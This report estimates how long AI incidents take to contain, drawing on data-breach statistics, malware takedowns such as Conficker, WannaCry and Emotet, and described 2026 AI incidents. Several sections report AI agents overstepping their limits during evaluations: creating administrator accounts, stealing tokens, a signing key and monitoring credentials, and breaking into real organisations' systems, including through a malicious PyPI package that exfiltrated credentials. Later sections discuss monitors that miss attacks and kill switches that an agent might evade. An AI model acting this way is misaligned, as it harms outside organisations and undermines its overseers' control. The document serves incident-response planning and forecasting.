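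In this distribution, responders contain 78% of incidents in less than the mean time of 64 days. The slowest tenth of incidents account for about 60% of all the days spent on containment.

The assumed median matters more for some questions than for others. Each row of the next table has a mean of 64 days.

| Assumed median | σ | Contained within 1 day | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
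| 40 days | 0.97 | Less than 0.1% | 139 days | 382 days |
| 20 days | 1.53 | 2% | 141 days | 695 days |
| 10 days | 1.93 | 12% | 118 days | 884 days |
| 5 days | 2.26 | 24% | 90 days | 956 days |
| 2 days | 2.63 | 40% | 58 days | 914 days |

The 90th percentile changes little. It can't exceed 146 days in any lognormal distribution with this mean, because a larger σ requires a smaller median. But the chance of containment within a day ranges from almost nothing to 40%. IBM's mean is therefore almost useless for predicting whether an incident will be contained within a day, though it helps somewhat in estimating how long a bad case might last. The SANS surveys are better evidence about containment within a day, and they support the values towards the bottom of the table.

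Under the same model, the recent year-to-year changes in IBM's mean time to contain could be chance. With a median of 20 days, individual durations have a standard deviation of about 195 days, so the average of 602 random cases would typically miss the true mean by about 8 days. IBM's mean fell from 64 days in 2024 to 60 in 2025, which IBM attributed partly to AI-driven defences, and returned to 64 in 2026.

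From 2017 to 2026, IBM's figure stayed between 60 and 75 days, with a standard deviation of about 5 days. That is slightly less variation than the 20-day model predicts. The real distribution may have a shorter tail than the model's, or the study may leave out the longest cases.

### Cases missing from the data

IBM's data must be missing some long cases. The 2026 study covers incidents from March 2025 onwards and came out by the end of July 2026, so no completed case in it can have lasted much more than 17 months. In the model with a 20-day median, fewer than 2% of containments take longer than that, but they contribute over a quarter of the mean. IBM also leaves out very large breaches, and the biggest in the 2025 edition involved 113,620 records.

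IBM's sample also leaves out very quick cases. If responders shut an intruder out before any records are at risk, there is no breach to study, and IBM excludes very small breaches. A developer that quickly stops a misbehaving model would therefore have no counterpart in the sample.

IBM also acknowledges that its sample is not random, so margins of error do not apply, and that the sample probably over-represents organisations with mature security programmes. It adds that nobody tested whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. Less prepared organisations would probably take longer to respond, although a leading AI developer may resemble the better-prepared ones.

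IBM also sells security products, and *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) promotes them alongside its findings. In one headline finding, organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security identified and contained breaches about 65 days faster than those that used none. Organisations that can afford such tools may also have larger teams and better logs, so the gap is weak evidence of the tools' effect. The commentary also doesn't always match the charts. The 2025 report says that internal security teams contained breaches two days faster than the year before, but its chart shows their time rising from 50 days to 52.

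This commercial interest is a bigger problem for claims about products than for the 64-day mean, which comes from Ponemon's interviews. Mandiant and Sophos sell response services too, and their cases come from their own clients.

### How closely AI incidents resemble breaches

An AI developer can switch off the system causing the harm, which most breached companies cannot do. A retailer, for example, has to work out which machines an intruder reached while keeping its shops open. The breach data show only a weaker form of this advantage, among organisations that kept their data in one place. In IBM's 2025 study, organisations took an average of 51 days to contain breaches of data kept on their own premises, about a quarter less than the 70 days they took when the data were spread over several kinds of environment. A developer that can stop every copy of a model without first tracing what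 it did should save much more time. GitLab's 30-minute target indicates what the operator of a centrally run service considers achievable, though it is a target rather than a record of actual response times, and it covers service failures rather than attacks.

Good logs should also help. Mandiant warns that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, too soon to find out how a year-long intrusion began, and Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for only seven days or even 24 hours. Investigators failed to find the root cause of 34% of the network intrusions that BakerHostetler handled in 2025, according to *BakerHostetler releases 2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (Kobus, Hoffman and Sessions, 2026). A developer that records its agents' actions is in a better position, although OpenAI did most of its reconstruction of the July events after the damage.

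Containment time also varies with who notices the problem. In the 2025 IBM data, organisations took an average of 52 days to contain breaches that their own security teams had found and 75 days to contain those that the attacker had revealed. The 52-day figure fits a developer whose own monitoring catches a misbehaving model, but probably not one that learns of the problem from a victim.

Security teams know how to recognise and respond to a stolen password, but less familiar behaviour can make a developer's staff hesitate, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. That hesitation could take longer than all the technical work, and attackers may make good use of the delay. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that criminals who break into a network now typically hand access to a partner within 22 seconds.

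Responsibility for an AI agent can be unclear, particularly when one company builds it and another runs it. Breaches that began with a supplier took longest to contain in IBM's 2025 study, at 71 days on average, compared with 51 for an insider's mistake. Agents also need their own logins, and many organisations keep poor track of these, so responders might not know which ones to revoke. Greene found that 73% of organisations use AI agents or other automations that need credentials, but no single safeguard, such as an approval process or an audit trail, was in use at more than 40%.

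IBM's figures on breaches involving AI are a poor substitute for data on AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, because they mostly cover data breaches in which AI was the way in or the target. About one in five organisations in the 2026 study reported an attack on an AI model or application, often through ordinary weaknesses such as badly configured cloud services. In the 2025 study, breaches involving "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval, took a mean of 62 days to contain, compared with 60 for all breaches.

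The two responses to the July 2026 incident offer a rough check on the model with a 20-day median. Hugging Face's containment time of at most 58 hours falls at or below the 8th percentile. OpenAI's 55 days, counted from the first sighting in May, falls at about the 75th. Both times are plausible under the model, though two cases are too few to confirm it.

The breach data are most useful where many organisations must each find and close their own compromised accounts, as after an AI-assisted cyberattack. For such incidents, a reasonable starting point is a median containment time of 2 to 20 days and a 90th percentile of two to five months. The median should be far shorter for a model that its developer can switch off. In that case, the breach figures mainly indicate how long containment could take if the shutdown misses something.

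## Using malware eradication as a base rate

A data breach usually happens inside one organisation, which can shut down or rebuild its own machines. A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, can infect millions of computers with almost as many owners. Worms and other mass infections are therefore a better guide to incidents that have spread beyond any one organisation's reach. Responders have sometimes disabled this kind of malware within hours, but removing it has usually taken far longer, and several of the best-known strains came back.

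### Disabling malware and removing it

Much of this malware builds a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by one operator. Each machine regularly contacts a control server for instructions. The server may have a fixed address, or the malware may generate a new list of domain names (web addresses) every day, and the operator needs to register only one of them. Responders can disable the botnet by seizing the server or registering the domains first. They then direct the machines to a sinkhole, a server that sends no instructions and records the IP addresses that contact it.

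A takedown may amount to containment, but it leaves the malware on the computers, and eradication requires someone to clean every machine. Responders also have to keep the takedown going. In late 2008 the security company FireEye shut out the operators of Srizbi, a large spam botnet, by registering its domains. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, this worked for about two weeks. FireEye then ran short of money to continue, and the operators regained control.

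### Six years of Conficker

Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, but about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January. The worm generated 250 domains a day. Security companies, researchers and the registries that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block all these domains. When the group went public on 12 February 2009, 83 days after the worm appeared, it had done this for every domain the worm would generate in the next ten days.

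The worm's author responded within days, releasing a new version on 16 February that could receive updates without using the listed domains. The next version, in circulation by early March, was set to use 50,000 domains a day from April, under more than 100 registries. The group missed two domains in March, and nearly a million machines upgraded in all. In April the operator used the upgraded machines to sell fake antivirus software.

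Members of the group told the Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the malware's author from controlling the botnet, and their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. ICANN (2010), which coordinates the domain name system, described a containment period of nearly a year. But by the definition used here, nobody contained Conficker in that time, because infected machines kept infecting others without orders. A year after its release, the two oldest versions were still on 5 to 13 million computers, and the number had levelled off. The version installed as an upgrade fell from over a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. The difference suggests that new infections were replacing the older versions about as fast as people removed them.

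*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the clean-up of the Conficker worm in 62 countries, using sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country, and nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so the owners of infected computers were less likely than other people to upgrade or replace them.

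Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to notify the owners of infected machines and help clean them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with these centres did better than others. Internet providers may have thought a disabled botnet too harmless to warn their customers about. Two North American providers that did send warnings said that some customers repeatedly ignored them and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

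### The WannaCry kill switch

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread using a leaked hacking tool. The outbreak began at about 08:00 UTC on 12 May 2017. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), the British researcher Marcus Hutchins describes finding reports at about 13:30 UTC that hospitals across the UK were under attack. He obtained a copy of the worm, saw it contact an unregistered domain, and registered the domain, which is a routine way to study botnets.

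The domain Hutchins registered turned out to be a kill switch. WannaCry tried to contact it before encrypting anything and quit if a server answered. Hutchins thinks the worm's developers meant this to detect the sealed-off systems that researchers use, where every address seems to answer. The registration took effect between 5.5 and 9.5 hours after the outbreak began and less than four hours after Hutchins noticed the outbreak. The researchers didn't know at first what the registration had done, and one of them wrongly concluded that it had set off the encryption.

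The switch stopped most of the damage but left the worm in circulation. *WannaCry* (2017), by Hutchins's employer Kryptos Logic, counted about 727,000 addresses that contacted the domain over roughly two weeks. They did so mostly because the worm was still breaking into unpatched machines. The switch worked only while a server answered, and botnets repeatedly flooded the servers with traffic. According to Adaptive Security, the worm could not reach the domain from networks that route traffic through a proxy server, so it kept encrypting files there.

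Nineteen months later, the kill-switch domain was still receiving contacts from almost 640,000 addresses in a week, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage*. Kryptos Logic had suggested in 2017 that infections persisted partly because owners saw no damage and assumed their machines were safe. The kill switch probably slowed the removal of the infection by making it harmless.

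Other people soon edited the worm. *WannaCry*, by msuiche, reports that one new variant on 14 May checked for a different domain, and registering that domain stopped it too. Another variant found that day had no working kill switch, but the part that encrypted files was broken. Its descendants displaced the original worm. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* examined 5.1 million attacks that Sophos software had blocked in the last three months of 2018. They involved 12,481 different files, and the original worm turned up only 40 times. Sophos obtained 2,725 of the files, all of which bypassed the kill switch and had the same kind of fault in the encrypting part. This was lucky, because a variant with neither a kill switch nor that fault could have started a second epidemic among the unpatched machines.

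### Botnets that came back

Gameover Zeus stole online banking passwords and delivered ransomware. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infections, says the malware's developers redesigned it in 2011 to let infected machines pass messages to one another, which made it harder to take down. Leslie Caldwell, then head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, described the operation against it in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks* (2014). Ukrainian authorities seized and copied key servers on 7 May 2014. On 28 May, the US government obtained court orders that let it redirect infected machines to a substitute server. Beginning on Friday 30 May, police seized servers in seven countries while the operators tried to keep control of their network. By Monday, responders had freed more than 300,000 computers from the operators' control.

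Computers infected with Gameover Zeus still had the malware on them after being redirected to a substitute server. On 11 July, nearly all the active infected machines were contacting only that server, but the number of infections had fallen by just 31%, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. CRN's *DOJ*, a trade-press report on the same court filing, gives the counts as 200,407 in early June and 137,863 on 7 July.

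By then a new version was already spreading. Dell SecureWorks found it in spam on 10 July, 41 days after the takeover. Police and their partners still controlled the old network, so the criminals had to infect new machines. Dell SecureWorks counted only 177 in its first 12 hours of monitoring. By mid-August the criminals were having some success, especially in the United States, according to TechCentral.ie's *Revived Gameover Zeus botnet keeps growing* (2014). US prosecutors had charged the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but nobody had made an arrest.

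Emotet, which installed other criminals' malware for them, stayed offline longer. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* announced on 27 January 2021 that investigators from eight countries had taken control of its servers. Police in Ukraine arrested two people. According to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*, one researcher who took part expected the operators to find recovery very hard because the team had also seized their backups.

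Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, saw no new Emotet until 15 November, 292 days after the takedown was announced. It came back through TrickBot, another botnet that had survived a takedown. TrickBot lost 94% of its core servers in October 2020, yet Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims over the following 11 months. According to The Hacker News (2022), the new Emotet began adding machines in earnest only in January 2022. ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* reports that it went quiet in July and started up again in November.

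Even when a botnet stays down, its customers can switch to other malware. After responders disrupted the password-stealing program Lumma in 2025, a rival called Vidar took its place, according to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). Containing one strain of malware can therefore take much less time than reducing the crime it was used for.

### Permission to clean other people's computers

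Police who control a botnet's servers can use them to send a removal program. After taking over Emotet, police sent infected machines a file that cut them off from the botnet and then uninstalled Emotet on 25 April 2021, 88 days after they announced the takeover. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes this as effectively wiping out the botnet. But the file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed, so many of those machines may still have been infected.

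In August 2023 the FBI took over the servers of Qakbot, a botnet dating from about 2008, found more than 700,000 infected computers and sent them an uninstaller, all within a few days. No one was arrested at the time, and Microsoft saw a new Qakbot campaign that December.

The clean-up of PlugX, a spying program, shows how long it can take to get permission to remove malware. The operators of one version, which spread on USB drives, had abandoned its control server. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the server's address for about $7, and soon at least 90,000 infected machines were contacting it each day. The malware had a built-in command to delete itself, but sending it would have meant changing other people's computers in many countries, so Sekoia left the decision to national authorities. France began its clean-up in July 2024. The FBI obtained its first warrant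 in August and had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers when it finished in early January 2025. That was 16 months after Sekoia took over the server, although a way to remove the malware had existed almost from the start. The clean-up also could not reach copies on USB drives that were not plugged in.

### A worm in a software library

Programmers build much of their software from packages, pieces of ready-made code that they download from public libraries. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm, the main library for the JavaScript language. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it used the key to add itself to the programmer's own packages.

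Within about a week of the worm's discovery, GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that showed signs of the worm. It did not have to ask thousands of owners because every package passed through its registry. But it could not replace the stolen keys to other services, or clean the computers of people who had already installed an infected package. On 24 November, ten weeks after the first outbreak, a second version appeared and spread to hundreds more packages.

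### Comparing the cases

| Malware | First appearance to disruption | Progress towards eradication | Return | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 83 days | Nearly a million machines left after six years | Author regained some machines within five weeks | Registries blocked the domains, but many owners did not patch |
| WannaCry | Less than 10 hours | Still common after two years | New variants within two days | One domain acted as a kill switch |
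| Gameover Zeus | More than 2 years | Infections down 31% after about a month | New version after 41 days | Court orders let police redirect machines, but the alleged leader stayed free |
| Emotet | More than 6 years | Mass uninstall after 88 days | After 292 days | Police controlled the servers, but another botnet spread it again |
| Qakbot | About 15 years | Mass uninstall within days | Within 4 months | Police controlled the servers, but made no arrests |
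| PlugX worm | About 3 years | US clean-up finished 16 months after takeover | None known | Warrants, a delete command and operators who had moved on |
| Shai-Hulud | About a week | Infected packages removed within about a week | After 10 weeks | One company ran the library |

The long times to disruption are poor estimates of how fast responders can work, because botnets such as Qakbot operated for years while police were investigating them or had other priorities. Once the operation against Gameover Zeus was under way, the takeover came 23 days after the first server seizure.

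Most of the fast disruptions were possible because the malware had a central control point. Legal authority mattered most for removal, since police cleaned far more machines by sending a command than national centres did by sending warnings. Patching matters most for self-spreading malware, because a cleaned machine that still has the flaw can be reinfected. The evidence on arrests is weaker. Emotet returned despite two arrests, while the PlugX worm has no known return and its operators had already lost interest. Whether malware returns probably depends on whether anyone with the skills to rebuild it is still free and still wants to.

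These cases also help show how long to wait before declaring an incident contained. The 14-day wait suggested earlier for a misbehaving model would have caught the WannaCry variants, but it would have missed the returns of Gameover Zeus, Shai-Hulud, Qakbot and Emotet. A 120-day wait would have caught all of these except Emotet. When the people behind an incident are still at large, a forecast question should use a wait of several months or leave recurrence to a separate question. These cases are all famous, though, and botnets that stay down after a takedown are less likely to become famous, so the sample may overstate how often incidents recur.

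### How a clean-up curve works

Clean-up often starts fast and then slows down. Computers that update automatically or have attentive owners lose the malware first. The remaining ones have no working antivirus software, have owners who ignore warnings, or have been forgotten.

The simplest model assumes that the same fraction of the remaining infections disappears every week. The half-life, h, is the time it takes for half of them to go, and the share left after time t is

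share left = 2^(−t/h), where h = 0.693 ÷ weekly rate of decline.

In the median country in Asghari and colleagues' study, the weekly rate was 0.009, which gives a half-life of 77 weeks. In the slowest countries it was about 0.005, which gives a half-life of more than two and a half years. The two counts for Gameover Zeus imply a half-life of 57 days, but they come from the first month of a heavily publicised campaign.

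| | Share left | Left out of 1 million | Time at Conficker's rate | Time at Gameover Zeus's early rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half-life | 50% | 500,000 | 1.5 years | 57 days |
| Two half-lives | 25% | 250,000 | 3 years | 115 days |
| Five half-lives | 3% | 31,000 | 7.4 years | 287 days |

Eradicating every copy takes much longer than the table suggests. Going from a million infected machines to one takes 20 half-lives, which is about 30 years at Conficker's rate and about three years at Gameover Zeus's. Neither rate would stay constant for that long, but the calculation shows why a forecaster should estimate the time to remove 90% or 99% of infections separately from the time to remove the last copy.

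Extrapolating from the first few weeks can badly underestimate how long cleanup will take when some machines are much slower to clean than others. Suppose 70% of infected machines have a half-life of 4 weeks and the other 30% have Conficker's half-life of 77 weeks. After 8 weeks, 45% of the infections are left, which looks like a half-life of 7 weeks. At that rate, fewer than 1% would remain after a year. In fact, 19% would remain, nearly all in the slow group.

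After Conficker peaked, infections in most countries fell at a nearly steady rate instead of following this curve. The peak came two years after the patch, so most owners who would ever act quickly had probably already done so, and the study mainly measured the slow group.

Counts of infected machines are also rough. Sinkholes record internet addresses, and one computer may use many addresses, or a whole office may share one. At the end of 2014, the Gameover Zeus sinkhole recorded about 1.9 million addresses in six weeks, although the official count had been 137,863 in July. Asghari and colleagues reduced the problem by counting addresses per hour, which misses many machines but a similar share each time. A half-life depends only on the ratio between counts, so it is more reliable than the counts as long as the method stays the same.

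### What carries over to AI systems

A central control point makes an AI incident easier to contain, as it does with malware. If criminals run thousands of AI agents through accounts with one developer, the developer can cut them all off at once on its own servers, without a court order. An AI system that has its own copy of its weights is more like Conficker, which kept spreading after responders had cut it off from its author. As with malware, removing copies from other people's computers in many countries would need permission in each country, and the PlugX case suggests that this can take more than a year when nobody treats the matter as urgent.

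AI models can be much larger than malware. WannaCry was a file of less than 4 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, more than 250,000 times as much. Moving that much data takes longer and is easier to notice, although smaller models would be less conspicuous.

Large models also need expensive, specialised chips, whereas Conficker could run unnoticed on an old office PC. Far fewer machines have such chips, and their owners usually want them for other work, so they have more reason to investigate unknown activity. Running copies of a large model should therefore persist on far fewer neglected computers than Conficker did. This might not hold for stored copies, since a file of weights can sit on an ordinary disk. Such a file would not contact a sinkhole, so responders could not count how many copies were left.

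The ability to adapt, however, is a reason to expect an AI agent to be harder to contain than malware. Conficker's author released a new version four days after the working group's announcement, and WannaCry's kill switch lasted two days before people began editing it out. In both cases a person had to study the defence and write new code. A capable AI agent could do that work itself, on many machines at once. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet within about a day of evaluations resuming in July 2026, while OpenAI still controlled the machines they ran on.

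For running copies of a large model, Conficker's 77-week half-life is probably far too long, and the rate at which disabled malware returned is a more useful guide. For stored copies or small models that run on ordinary computers, the half-life could be too short, because although Conficker kept reinfecting machines by itself, its author had abandoned it and nobody was changing it to get around new defences.

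## Estimating how fast a developer can stop a model it still runs

A developer whose model runs on machines it controls can end the processes itself, whereas responders to Conficker depended on millions of strangers to clean their own computers. This makes it the most favourable of the four cases. Recent examples suggest that stopping a model usually takes hours once someone decides to do it. The longer delays came before that decision, or after a fix that failed.

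### From alert to stop

A full response has six steps. A monitoring system pages someone, who diagnoses the problem and gets authority to act. Responders then halt the model, revoke any credentials it obtained, and verify that nothing is still running.

In OpenAI's response of 19 July 2026, responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after an alert about unusual account activity. They only later connected the alert to the ExploitGym evaluation. Most of the delay probably went on diagnosis and deciding what to do, since ending a process takes seconds once you know which one to end.

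People with the authority to act can do little with it if they lack the facts. When responders found an unauthorised administrator account on 5 July, the leaders in charge of incident response either did not know that agents had built a message board or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days later.

A system is harder to halt the more machines it runs on. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but that powerful AI systems run on many servers and can't be shut off from a single point. OpenAI is still developing a tool that would let responders halt every evaluation of a given type across the company.

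Revoking credentials can take longer than halting the model. An agent created an administrator account at 16:48 on 19 July, and responders deleted it at 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after they began stopping runs. On 9 July, agents had also obtained access tokens valid for a year. They later stole a signing key that let anyone holding it create new administrator credentials, so deleting accounts would not have kept an intruder out unless someone also changed the key.

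Verification depends on monitoring tools that responders can trust. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no tampering with it, but a responder who learned of the theft during an incident would have to check the tool before relying on an absence of alerts.

Responders can take these steps out of order, halting the model first and diagnosing the problem afterwards, though this loses some work if the alert turns out to be false.

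### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its test records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of three organisations.

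In the tests, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that supplied the test environments. When Claude could not reach its fictional target, it searched elsewhere and mistook real companies for part of the test.

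The earliest of these incidents took place in April 2026. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, found transcripts that suggested internet access, and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It identified all three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The first incident had therefore gone undetected for between 84 and 113 days before the review.

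Stopping the evaluations prevented new break-ins but did not revoke the credentials Claude had already taken. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity, so they had no reason to replace those credentials before 27 July. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July. The risk was probably small with no agents running, but under a strict definition of containment, at least part of the incident remained uncontained for a week or more.

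One of the incidents was over too quickly for any human response. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, where it was available for about an hour. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into its systems. PyPI's security software then removed the package, weeks or months before Anthropic knew about it. Even if Anthropic had received an alert as soon as the package appeared, a response as fast as OpenAI's on 19 July would have come four hours too late for those 15 systems.

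A model may also stop by itself. In one incident, an unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and ended the attack. But Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion in all four of its runs and carried on. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents, and the possibility that a model will stop itself doesn't justify shortening the estimate.

### Withdrawing a product

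Product withdrawals are a better test than evaluations of how fast a developer can halt a model that many people are using. Evaluations are easy to stop because they have no customers.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the release finished on Friday 25 April and that the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This change removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours.

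Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a post from Tuesday 29 April in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paying users. Full withdrawal therefore took two to three days from detection. OpenAI was trying to keep the service stable for its users, who numbered 500 million a week according to its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A developer facing a dangerous model could switch it off, and would not need the day OpenAI spent keeping the service stable.

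In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began producing extremist posts and called itself "MechaHitler" in some of them. xAI traced this to an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, so the bot was disabled at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. Willison (2025) quotes xAI as saying it noticed the behaviour that morning. If "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon Pacific time, xAI took three to nine hours to contain the incident after noticing it.

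xAI also ran experiments to find which lines in Grok's instructions had caused the posts. Responders need that kind of answer before they can safely switch a bot back on, but they don't need it to switch the bot off.

Anthropic opposed the withdrawal that has the best-documented start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an export-control order covering its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and Anthropic complied by removing both models for everyone.

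IsDown's copy of Anthropic's status notice, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), is timestamped 00:50 on 13 June, and IsDown's log of Claude outages (2026) confirms that this is UTC. The notice therefore went up about three and a half hours after the order arrived, although Anthropic may have cut off access somewhat earlier or later. The suspension covered Claude's website, its API and two other products, according to The Next Web (2026).

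Amazon also offers Claude models to its cloud customers, so Anthropic did not run every copy itself. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions. The notice is timed 01:26, apparently also in UTC, which would be about four hours after the order. The software company Notion, which had built Fable 5 into its product, announced that it had disabled the model at 3:04 a.m., according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). Notion's users had probably lost access by then, because Anthropic or Amazon could cut off the model without Notion's involvement.

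| Event | Start | Time to first effective measure | Time to fuller stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Problem clear on Sunday | Less than a day | Two to three days |
| Grok posts, 2025 | xAI notices in the morning | About 3 to 9 hours | The same |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Order arrives | About 3.5 hours | About 4 hours, including Amazon |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Review finds suspicious transcripts | Less than a day | More than a week to notify every victim |
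| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Alert of 19 July | 5.6 hours | About a day |

Except in the GPT-4o rollback, these developers halted their models within a day of the starting point shown. The June case is probably close to the minimum time for a large product when nobody has prepared a faster method, because Anthropic had nothing to diagnose and was legally required to act.

### Shutdown rules and response plans

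OpenAI has since adopted a rule that should shorten diagnosis. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and OpenAI aims to have staff notified within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

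The rule changes what happens when responders are unsure. On 19 July, they apparently kept investigating while the agents kept working. Under the new rule, an unresolved alert at 12:03 would have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets and five hours before the actual stop.

It is less clear that the rule would have worked on 27 June, when on-call staff investigated the scanning of the research network and let the run continue. They knew the activity was real, so under a strict reading of the rule they would have had to pause the run. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and someone who thinks an agent's behaviour is harmless may well rate the alert as minor. The deadline helps only if the definition of a severe alert covers behaviour that staff have not seen before.

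OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is a reasonable test, though an easy one, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done. Axios reports that in ten trials on 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitors missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Such misses would mostly lengthen dwell time, but they also mean that a lack of further alerts after a shutdown is poor evidence that the shutdown was complete.

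Automation could remove the wait for a human. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond, and Axios reports that the company's goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and block the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but an agent like OpenAI's, which created its own administrator accounts, would be a severe test of that claim.

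SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026) reports that few of the top developers had published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control. The finding comes from Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that studies safety practices at AI companies. A company may have a good plan that it keeps private, and OpenAI had an incident response plan before July. But outsiders can't check how long an unpublished plan allows for each step, or whether anyone has rehearsed it. A forecaster should therefore give a plan little weight until a timed drill or a real incident supports it.

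China has gone further in writing down a common procedure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidelines that TC260, a national standards committee, issued in September 2025 for companies offering generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They divide the work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, the same phases Chinese law uses for natural disasters.

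Zhang and colleagues suggest that in the response phase developers fix problems rapidly, restrict public and internal access to dangerous models, and report to the authorities, but they don't give a number of hours for any of these steps. An agreed severity scale should still save time, but it does little to help with the hardest judgement at OpenAI, which was whether unfamiliar behaviour belonged on such a scale at all.

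### Why reporting deadlines are a poor guide

The deadlines in laws on AI incidents are for reporting incidents to a government, not for containing them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California's Senate Bill 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

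A developer can meet any of these reporting deadlines while the model is still running, and may still have to file a report even if it stops the model in ten minutes. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European rules exist to help regulators identify and reduce systemic risks, and to narrow the gap between what regulators know and what AI companies know. So a forecaster should not treat a statutory deadline of "72 hours" as an estimate of containment time, or even as an upper limit on it.

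Reporting deadlines could speed up containment indirectly if a report prompts someone else to ask questions. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to the security incident that OpenAI opened at 19:50 on 5 July, and the incident had met the law's definition, the report would have been due at 19:50 on 8 July, more than two days before agents first took private data from Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

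Reports could also improve future forecasts. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. If California required each report to give the times of detection and containment, forecasters would have better data within a few years.

### Commercial pressure

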